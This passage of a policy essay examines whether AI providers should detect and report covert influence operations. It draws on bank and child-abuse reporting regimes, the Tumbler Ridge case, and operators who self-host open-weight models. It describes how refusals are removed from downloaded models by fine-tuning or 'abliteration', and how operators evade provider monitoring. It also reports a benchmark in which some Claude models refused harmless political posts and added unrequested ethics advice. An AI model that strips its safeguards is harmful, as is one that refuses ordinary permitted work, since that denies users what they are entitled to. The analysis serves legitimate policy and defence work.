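American courts might also object to compulsory publication. In 2024 a federal appeals court found parts of a California law probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as disinformation and foreign political interference. A requirement to publish the number of confirmed operations has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge, because a count is more factual than a company's definition of disinformation, but some provider would probably sue.

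The privacy objection is harder to answer. Geist (2026) argues in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that a chatbot prompt is much like a search query, an email or a text message and deserves the same protection from proactive monitoring. He would prefer a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The best reply is that providers already scan conversations to enforce their own rules. LawAI thinks AI labs probably already do some lawful monitoring of users who have consented. A law could limit who reads flagged conversations and how long companies keep them.

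That reply is only partly convincing, because a user who dislikes one company's scanning can choose another provider but can't escape scanning that the law requires of all of them. Geist's argument therefore seems decisive against a full monitoring duty. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, which still involves some scanning but lets a provider begin with tips, known patterns and groups of linked accounts.

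Small companies can't staff investigations, so they should not have a duty to search for influence operations. They could still report what they happen to confirm and pass suspicious cases to a shared body with its own investigators. Some operators would move to smaller services as a result, so a regulator would need the power to extend the duty to any small service that attracts them.

A duty that applies only when a provider knows about an operation also rewards companies for not looking. Legislators can reduce this problem by treating a provider as knowing what it had good reason to know, such as the contents of a credible tip it never opened. Regulators could also punish a missing or neglected process more heavily than a wrong judgement. Neither measure helps if a provider receives no tips, which is the main reason to add a duty of reasonable care for large companies.

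The most serious objection to a strong duty is that governments could misuse it. An exile who runs five pseudonymous accounts through a VPN to protect relatives at home can look like they are running a small influence operation. If companies had to inform the authorities, they could end up handing over that person's identity. They could also alert a government that they had discovered an operation it was running itself. Schroeder and colleagues, who favour mandatory detection on platforms, acknowledge that governments could use badly designed mandates to punish selected companies.

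Legislators can address much of this concern by keeping users' identities out of routine reports and sending the reports to a body that ministers don't control. Where no such body exists, a provider should send indicators only to the platforms, not to the state. The duty would be weaker in those countries, but a stronger one could do more harm than the operations it uncovered.

### What other industries show

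US banks have something close to a monitoring duty. They must watch for suspicious transactions and normally report them to the Treasury within 30 days. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes the process as time-consuming, subjective and inconsistent, with late filings and reports of uneven quality.

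Evidence on the usefulness of banks' reports is mixed. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports, and law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that median held overall, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. But law enforcement can also search the database of reports without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that more than 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies used reports from financial institutions between 2015 and 2018. The database is evidently useful, although most individual reports may not be.

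Banks file so many reports partly because suspicion alone triggers the duty to report and the penalties for not reporting are high. If AI providers had to report every suspicious account, they might file just as many. If they had to report only confirmed operations, each large provider might file a few dozen reports a year, which a small office could read.

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), but doesn't require them to search for it. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse material, notes that AI developers and the platforms that host AI tools have these reporting duties too. The law leaves searching optional for a constitutional reason. If the government ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and prosecutors could lose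 evidence that the companies had collected without a warrant.

When searching is optional, some companies report far more than others. Of the 36.2 million reports NCMEC received in 2023, Facebook sent 17.8 million and Apple sent 267. The gap mostly reflects how much each company searches, though their services also differ. Researchers at Stanford found in 2024 that police often couldn't tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger, partly because companies left out important details. A reporting rule therefore needs to specify what a report must contain as well as when it is due.

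Software can also recognise known abuse images by comparing them with a database, but no equivalent database could identify a covert influence operation. Even detecting abuse images, a much easier task, produces painful mistakes. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

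Data-breach notification may be the better model for deadlines. Under EU law, a company must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and can supply details later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that US state notification laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. That benefit is modest, but the evidence for it is better than any for a duty to report influence operations.

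Some companies will break a law that requires them to report. Uber hid a 2016 breach that affected 57 million people and paid the hackers $100,000. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief over the cover-up. Without a legal duty, the concealment would have been embarrassing but much harder to punish.

### The Tumbler Ridge attacker

In 2026 Canadians argued about how much an AI company should know before it reports a user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems had flagged an account for possible violent activity, and the company banned it without telling the police. About eight months later, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

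O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had looked at the account but had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time, OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria and would now refer the same account. It discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public.

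Several proposals followed. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes) called for Canada to bring chatbots under its online safety law immediately. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) argued for a duty on AI companies to protect or warn. Its title refers to a 1976 California ruling that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient threatens. A commentary in Fortune (2026) favoured a narrow duty to warn that would apply only after a system had flagged the user, but noted that violent language in AI conversations often identifies no target. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposed mandatory reports of clear threats and an independent expert panel for difficult cases. It conceded that mandatory reporting might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not necessarily clear.

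*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warned that companies would send the police many ambiguous referrals. It pointed out that the police already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. That also supports a referral, because the police could have combined the chats with what they knew, but it doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the similar accounts it banned that month belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

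Canada has so far responded with Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June. The first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada does not require companies to search for harmful content. It would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the national police, with the threshold starting at "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's old one, but it would be guidance rather than a duty. Operators of large chatbots would have to publish their criteria for notifying the police and the number of notifications made.

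Critics think even this goes too far. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will encourage companies to be overcautious. British Columbia's attorney general wants the law to go further, including changes to the Criminal Code. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) quotes Robert Diab, a law professor, who thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by early December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year.

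For violence, the bill's threshold seems about right. A ban alone shouldn't lead to a police report, since people lose accounts for many reasons. But if a trained reviewer has reasonable grounds to suspect that a user may kill someone, the company should report it even without a named target or date.

Influence operations need a different rule from threats of violence. A potential attacker is usually one person whom local police can visit, and who may still have a gun after losing access to a chatbot. An influence operator is often abroad, where police in the target country can't reach them. Platforms, other providers, election officials and the operation's targets are the ones who can respond, and they seldom need to see private conversations. Providers also usually have time to check the evidence, because a day's delay rarely leads to a death.

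The two kinds of case sometimes overlap, as they did in the Central African Republic and in the impersonation of the Iranian activist. If an operation could get someone killed, the provider should follow the rule for violence and warn whoever can protect that person, which in the Iranian case would not be the local police.

Bill C-34 would do little about influence operations. Its closest provision would require large social networks to label harmful content that automated accounts have made more prominent. The bill deals with content such as terrorism and hatred, so it generally wouldn't apply to 200 fake accounts posting ordinary political comments.

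### Choices that decide whether a duty works

The number of reports a duty produces depends largely on what triggers it. A provider should have to report an influence operation when a reviewer who has read the evidence finds that linked accounts are producing political content while hiding who is behind it. The provider should also have to report if following its own published procedure would have led to that finding. Otherwise it could avoid the duty by leaving cases unfinished. The duty should apply whether or not the operator is foreign, so that it covers operations by the provider's own government.

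The body that receives reports should be independent of both ministers and providers. It might be an electoral commission in some countries and a body modelled on a data-protection authority in others. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body to monitor AI systems that escape human control, independent of developers and of any single country, and funded from outside the industry. The same design would also suit influence reports, because a government could not easily suppress a case about itself if the body's members in other countries had received it too.

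Reporting deadlines have to take elections into account. In the invented case, a 72-hour limit would leave officials 18 days before the vote, while the 30-day limit for US banks would expire after it. The first notice could be short, and the provider could send the attribution and evidence of reach later. The provider should notify the independent body within 24 hours when a vote is less than a month away.

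A size threshold should be based on the number of users rather than computing power. The advanced-AI laws in the EU, California and New York focus on the most powerful models, but translating propaganda doesn't require one. Anthropic found that none of its September 2026 influence cases involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. C-34 is a sensible template. It covers chatbots above a user threshold that the government would set, and lets the government add smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk. For influence operations, an independent regulator should make that decision instead of the government.

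Providers also need legal protection when they report in good faith. US banks can't normally be sued by customers for filing a suspicious-activity report, and a provider that privately sends indicators to a platform should have similar protection. That protection should not cover careless public accusations. A company like BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which denies running the Malaysian platform, should still be able to sue if a provider names it without adequate evidence.

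Banned users should be able to appeal to someone who did not work on the original investigation. C-34 would let people contest some removals of sexual content from social networks, but would not give banned chatbot users an equivalent right. The provider should tell users in general terms why it banned them, and delay this only if telling them would endanger someone or ruin an active investigation. If an appeal succeeds, the provider should restore the account and send a correction to everyone who received the original report.

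Publishing totals would be the easiest duty for providers to meet, and outsiders might learn the most from it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic already publishes figures on banned accounts, appeals and reports of child abuse material. For influence operations, a provider should publish how many it suspected, confirmed, reported and publicly described, along with the number of successful appeals and the typical time between the first flag and the ban. It should also break down confirmed cases by country of origin, including the provider's home country. A provider could inflate its count by splitting one operation into ten, so the regulator would need to define what counts as one operation and have an auditor check a sample.

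## What remains when operators run open-weight models

Every duty discussed so far depends on some company being able to see the operator's account, but an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no account.

If the Bangladeshi operator behind "fake_news_3.py" had run an open-weight model on their own machine, the script would have sent it the same requests. Anthropic would have had no logs to search and none of the 29 accounts to connect or ban. The videos would still have gone up on YouTube, which would have been the first company with a chance to notice them.

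The provider also loses its early view of an operation, because the drafts and plans stay on the operator's disk. A provider can add a new detection tool after each case, but it can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it until somebody removes them. One way to remove them is to train the model further on examples of compliance. Another, known as abliteration, is to find the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edit the model's parameters to suppress it. Volunteers publish the resulting "uncensored" models, so an operator doesn't need the skill to make one. Losing the refusals matters most for dangerous requests. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the operator in the Central African Republic, but an uncensored model on the operator's laptop probably would have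 named them.

### "Cyber special operations"

The fullest account of an operation that reportedly used local models exists because one of its staff also used ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT for help against Sanae Takaichi and had used it to edit regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations".

One of them claimed that 300 operators were at work in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. They described thousands of accounts, millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands of posts across more than 300 foreign platforms. The user referred to over 100 tactics. Operators said they had posted abuse at Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government on X, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also said they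 had made dozens of copies of his account so that people searching for him would find the fakes. Other operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. A security official described forging documents from a US county court to get a platform to take something down, though that attempt was never completed.

The user said the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content and internal paperwork, mostly by running open-weight models on their own machines. According to a monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images.

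OpenAI could match some of the other claims to public evidence. The user described a campaign of fake obituaries and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive, and Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. OpenAI also found five Bluesky accounts impersonating Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. But it could not confirm which models the teams used. "Experimented" may not mean much, and officials have a reason to mention AI to their superiors. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund report, describes a national drive to put AI into many areas of government work. Some indirect support comes from a Pixiv account that posted cartoons attacking Takaichi and labelled them as AI-generated. OpenAI's models do not appear to have made them, so another model presumably did, though not necessarily a local one.

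The posts drew little response. By the user's count, the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. Platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days, and none of the videos OpenAI found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views. The harassment may have worked better. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up, and OpenAI found in November 2025 that X had restricted Hui Bo's account, but could not establish why.

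If the user had edited these reports with DeepSeek-R1 on an office computer, OpenAI would have had almost none of this to publish.

### CopyCop

The evidence of self-hosted models is stronger for CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites also known as Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted about 300 new sites in the first nine months of 2025. The company attributes them to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had earlier reported that the GRU paid for the servers on which Dougan ran his models.

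Dougan has been open about the method. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no good models for amplifying Russian news, and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain Western models on. In an interview on French television, he showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally.

The websites also contain evidence. One article on a fake American news site included model output giving a knowledge cut-off of January 2023. Based on that date and Dougan's mention of an uncensored Llama, Recorded Future suggested two modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Models often get their own cut-off date wrong, and Recorded Future picked these two partly because they were the most popular. The exact model is therefore a guess, but it is much more certain that CopyCop ran its own model.

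Recorded Future thinks removing the refusals made the model worse at following instructions, which would explain why such notes ended up in published articles. That may be right, but a model this small makes mistakes anyway. Operators with a newer model, or a script that checks for stray notes, would leave fewer of these clues.

CopyCop's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale, further than most operations that providers have reported. Pro-Russian influencers spread the network's few targeted stories, and its AI-written articles don't seem to be the reason for this reach. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabricated stories or come up on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. A year earlier, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) had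 found little or no amplification of the AI-generated content, and judged that people had probably written the targeted stories. The network used the model to fill its sites so that they looked like newspapers.

### GoLaxy

Goldstein and Benson published a leaked archive from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that monitors and manipulates social media, in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress. They also describe fake personas that DeepSeek's AI would tailor to individual targets. GoLaxy denied everything to The New York Times. After the newspaper contacted the company, parts of its website disappeared, including a section on its government relationships. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, but according to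 Defense One (2025), nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it.

The Record describes an "AI persona army" that is already operating. Ohlberg is more cautious, saying that the accounts researchers identified from the files were at an early stage, that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing, and that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook. Ohlberg's reading is more convincing because internal documents often overstate what a product can do.

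The public accounts also don't establish that GoLaxy runs DeepSeek's models on its own machines. If GoLaxy uses DeepSeek's hosted service instead, DeepSeek has the logs. That makes little difference to anyone outside China, since DeepSeek publishes no threat reports and any notice under China's reporting duty would go to the Chinese authorities.

GoLaxy is one of many such firms. Ohlberg traces their growth to a 2016 directive that required government offices at every level to respond promptly to online criticism, which led police, courts, hospitals and universities to buy monitoring services. Some small cities now want the services to cover foreign platforms too. The firms have struggled to find staff who write foreign languages well, a problem that a language model solves.

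A ban can also push an operator towards open-weight models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company has seen actors switch after its safeguards or enforcement caused them too much trouble. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the security authorities, and the government then deployed it locally with other models. An influence operator could switch models in the same way.

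### Why some operators still use ChatGPT and Claude

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* argued in 2025 that covert operators could not safely rely on another company's servers, because the company might discover them. Many operators took this risk in 2026. Iranian officials wrote ministry documents with Claude, the staff behind "Dark Clark" wrote to their superior with ChatGPT, and Chinese operators used ChatGPT to attack American data centres. OpenAI called the Chinese operators' choice of American AI ironic and said it could not determine the reason for it.

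Convenience is probably a large part of why operators still use hosted models. A subscription is cheap and needs no technical skill, whereas running a good model locally takes hardware and someone to maintain it. A ban is also a mild penalty, because the operator can open another account. Some operators may prefer ChatGPT's English, or work for contractors who are paid for volume rather than secrecy.

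Another explanation, suggested by the case of the "cyber special operations" user, is that operators choose a model for each task. That unit reportedly used local models for its operations, while one of its members used ChatGPT for planning advice and polished prose. If this is common, providers will continue to see only small parts of operations that mostly run elsewhere.

### What the models will write

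*AI Propaganda factories with language models* tested whether commodity hardware is enough to produce political comments in bulk. It used four models: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral Small and Gemini Nano, which runs inside Google's Chrome browser. The three with published sizes have 24 to 30 billion parameters. Each model played eight political personas, including an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one, in 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each persona replied twice per thread, once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused.

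Qwen3 then scored how well each reply fitted its persona, on a scale of 1 to 5. The models averaged between 3.9 and 4.4, and scores varied more by persona than by model. When the extreme personas argued back, the share of their replies that counted as strongly ideological rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

No human read the replies for the study, so it doesn't show whether anyone would find them persuasive or believable. Qwen3 judged its own replies, which could have biased the scores in its favor, but it gave them the lowest persona scores of the four models. The absence of refusals is not very surprising, because arguing for a political position on a forum is a normal thing to ask for. The models were also poor at keeping to length. When they answered the original post, at most a quarter of any model's replies came within 20% of the 300-character target.

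A harder test measures whether a model will promote a claim that a hostile state is actually spreading. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from a system that collects about a million items a week from outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts the claims, estimates how much harm each would do if many people believed it, and samples 50 of the more harmful ones. The scores exclude claims that a fact-check finds to be true.

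Each claim goes to 17 models from 8 providers in four framings, from a plain request for a social media post to a role as a news influencer or campaigner. Another model judges the answers, and its judgments matched human labels 92.3% of the time. The integrity score is the share of answers that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse. In July 2026, scores ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%.

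The table shows open-weight and closed models separately, which Quelle and colleagues do not do. It classifies each model by whether the developer normally releases the weights of that model family. The last two columns show how often the models wrote the requested post in two control tests.

| Models | Weights | Integrity score | Harmless political facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
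| Anthropic Claude (3) | Closed | 86.8–91.0% | 70–72% | 55–83% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 (3) | Closed | 46.4–55.5% | 95–97% | 77–82% |
| Google Gemini (2) | Closed | 34.3–36.2% | 98–100% | 90–95% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Open | 74.7% | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 (2) | Open | 33.4–38.3% | 96% | 18–41% |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 33.5% | 91% | 86% |
| Z.ai GLM 5.2 | Open | 24.4% | 99% | 92% |
| Google Gemma 4 31B | Open | 21.7% | 97% | 97% |
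| Mistral Ministral (3) | Open | 9.3–12.1% | 95–97% | 94–98% |

The eight closed models average 61% and the nine open-weight models 29%, but the groups overlap a good deal. Kimi K3 did better than every OpenAI and Google model, while the two Gemini models did about as badly as DeepSeek's. The three small Mistral models pull the open-weight average down. In more than 60% of their answers, they complied and added invented details to the claim.

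The first control asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Anthropic's models often fell short here too, so some of their high scores come from avoiding political posts in general. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, tended to add unrequested advice about journalism ethics. But general caution explains only part of the result, because Haiku complied with 70% of the harmless requests and only 9% of the propaganda requests. The Ministral models barely distinguished between the two.

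The second control used 50 well-documented facts that the Chinese government dislikes, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of these, compared with 96% of the harmless facts. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts sent to Kimi K3 before the model could answer, and Quelle and colleagues counted these blocks as refusals. A downloaded copy of Kimi would not have that filter, so its score of 74.7% may be too high for an operator with the hardware to run one. The scores also describe each model as released, before anyone removes its refusals.

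All the prompts were in English, and the benchmark measures whether models will write propaganda, not whether it works. Still, an operator who switched from ChatGPT to most of these open-weight models would get fewer refusals. Switching from Gemini would make less difference.

### Who is left in the threat reports

*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary on hacking by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If influence operators do the same, threat reports will increasingly describe careless operators.

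An invented example shows how misleading the numbers could become. Suppose 100 operations use a provider's model, and 60 are careless and 40 are careful. The provider finds 70% of the careless ones and 30% of the careful ones. The next year, 30 of the careful operations move to their own hardware, and 20 new ones start there.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All operations | 100 | 120 |
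| Operations using the provider's model | 100 | 70 |
| Careless operations found | 42 | 42 |
| Careful operations found | 12 | 3 |
| Total found | 54 | 45 |
| Detection rate on the provider's service | 54% | 64% |

Activity has risen by a fifth, while reported cases have fallen by a sixth. The provider's detection rate has improved, although its investigators are no more skilled. A seeded test would not reveal the problem, because it only measures what a provider finds among its own users. Careful operations now make up 7% of published cases, down from 22%, so anyone judging by those cases would also think operators had become clumsier.

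Published cases have so far become more numerous, so they show no sign of a mass departure, but they don't rule one out either.

Distribution platforms could help measure the shift to open-weight models. When Meta or X removes an operation that posted AI-written text, it could send samples to the main providers, which would search their logs for matches. Some searches would fail because operators had edited the text or the provider had deleted the conversation. But if the share of operations that no provider recognised rose year after year, the most likely explanation would be that operators had moved to models nobody monitors.

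### Whether reach is the real bottleneck

If anyone can produce propaganda on a home computer, the lack of an audience may be what holds most operations back. OpenAI takes roughly this view. The "Fish Food" tweets support it, since their views were largely in line with the follower counts of the accounts that posted them. The Chinese police unit's 50,000 posts and CopyCop's unread articles support it too. On this view, open-weight models make propaganda easier to produce but don't make it easier to reach an audience.

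The argument is convincing for comments from fake accounts with no followers, but there are at least four kinds of operation it doesn't fit well.

Good text can win an audience. The Iranian operators behind "Bogus Bylines" reached readers because their articles were written well enough for editors to accept them.

Influence operations that rely on private conversations don't need a large audience. The group that impersonated an Iranian activist wanted the trust of particular people, and had the activist's real contacts. *AI Propaganda factories* cites an experiment in which a specially trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4o at persuasion in several settings. People in such experiments have already agreed to pay attention, so the result doesn't show whether an operator could reach an audience. It does suggest that a small local model could be persuasive enough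 once an operator has somebody's attention.

Harassment can succeed without persuading anyone. Ohlberg points out that even simple networks of fake accounts can silence people by flooding a discussion or reporting their posts in bulk. A post insulting a dissident can succeed without getting any likes if the dissident is its only intended reader.

Finally, some operators may be writing text for AI models to learn from. Dougan has said openly that he wants to influence what models learn. Quelle and colleagues note that the Moscow-based Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, which some researchers think it intended for AI training data and chatbots. They also cite a study in Nature which found that models rate governments more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight control of its media. That study concerns state media in general and doesn't show that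 Pravda or CopyCop has changed any model's answers. If publishing text for models does work, an operation's influence would depend far more on how much it publishes than on how many people read it.

Reach is therefore the main limit on mass posting, which is most of what providers have reported, but it is a weaker limit on the operations a careful, well-funded operator would be most likely to run.

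### What works against an operator with their own hardware

| Measure | Operator who pays a hosting service | Operator with their own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosting services | Works where the host is under the duty | No effect |
| Tests and refusals built in before release | Some effect, if the host offers only the original model | Little effect, because the operator can remove refusals |
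| Detection by distribution platforms | Works | Works |
| Action against domains, payments and firms for hire | Raises costs | Raises costs |
| Public investigation | Works, usually after publication | Works, usually after publication |

A hosting service sees as much of its customers as a model provider does, so it should have the same duties as a provider of its size. Several companies may handle the same request. Quelle and colleagues, for instance, reached all 17 models through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to other services. The company that holds the customer's account should have the duty to investigate, and the others should report any signs of misuse to it. A company that only rents out bare servers doesn't normally see the prompts, so it could reasonably be required to check who its customers are and follow up credible tips, but not to search their machines.

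How many operators a duty on hosts would reach depends on the size of the model they want to run. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming computer has. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which would take 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. A lone operator in rural Bangladesh would have to rent that hardware, though the GRU would not. Operators who rent could also avoid the duty by using a host in a country that doesn't impose it.

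Developers should test a model for this kind of misuse before they release its weights, and test it again after trying to strip out its refusals. The second test shows what an operator could do with the model on their own hardware. Publishing both results would help platforms and election officials know what to expect. The EU's duty to assess manipulation won't make developers do this for small models, which fall far below its threshold of 10^25 training operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which by the usual formula takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the threshold.

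Refusals are still worth building in, since they deter people who won't look for an uncensored version. But withholding weights solely to prevent influence operations would achieve little, because the models people have already downloaded are good enough for mass posting and can't be recalled. *AI Propaganda factories* argues for detecting campaigns and disrupting their infrastructure instead of restricting access to models, which seems right for this risk.

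Distribution platforms have the best chance of catching an operator with private hardware, because the posts have to appear on a platform. The GoLaxy documents suggest that platform detection already has an effect. Ohlberg reports that it forced firms such as GoLaxy to give up bulk automation and imitate human behaviour. Each GoLaxy persona posts from one device with a stable internet address and keeps to a single time zone. Such accounts are harder to catch, but running a thousand of them costs far more than running a thousand copies of one script.

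Stronger enforcement by platforms can also help operators, as the complaints against Hui Bo show. If a platform restricts accounts when enough people report them, operators can coordinate complaints to get their targets restricted. Platforms should check whether complaints are coordinated before acting on them, and give account holders a quick appeal.

Websites are easier to replace than established social media accounts, but shared registration and hosting details can link them to one another. CopyCop's operators registered the 35 American sites on a single day and put almost all of them on one server. They used at least 43 throwaway email addresses for their French sites. The sites typically lie dormant or publish filler until the network needs one for a fabricated story. Suspending the whole batch before any are used this way would deprive the operators of a stock of plausible newspapers,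 though they could buy new domains cheaply and have begun to host copies of sites at one another's addresses.

Sanctions have a mixed record. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise at the end of December 2024, and CopyCop then had its busiest year for new websites. Financial pressure should work better on firms that need Western banks, customers or suppliers. French authorities can investigate LKM, but GoLaxy's listed customers include Chinese security and military bodies that don't care about US sanctions. Outsiders still have some leverage over Chinese firms. Ohlberg found that some Chinese apps for managing paid commenters were still available in Apple's store, and urged Western universities to scrutinize partnerships with the research institutes behind these firms.

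Public investigators can work without the model's logs. They identified CopyCop's methods from stray notes in its articles, server records and Dougan's own interviews, and learned about GoLaxy from a leak, company websites and public tenders. This work is slow and often depends on somebody's mistake, but it is the only measure in the table that can identify the people behind an operation if they have never been any company's customers.
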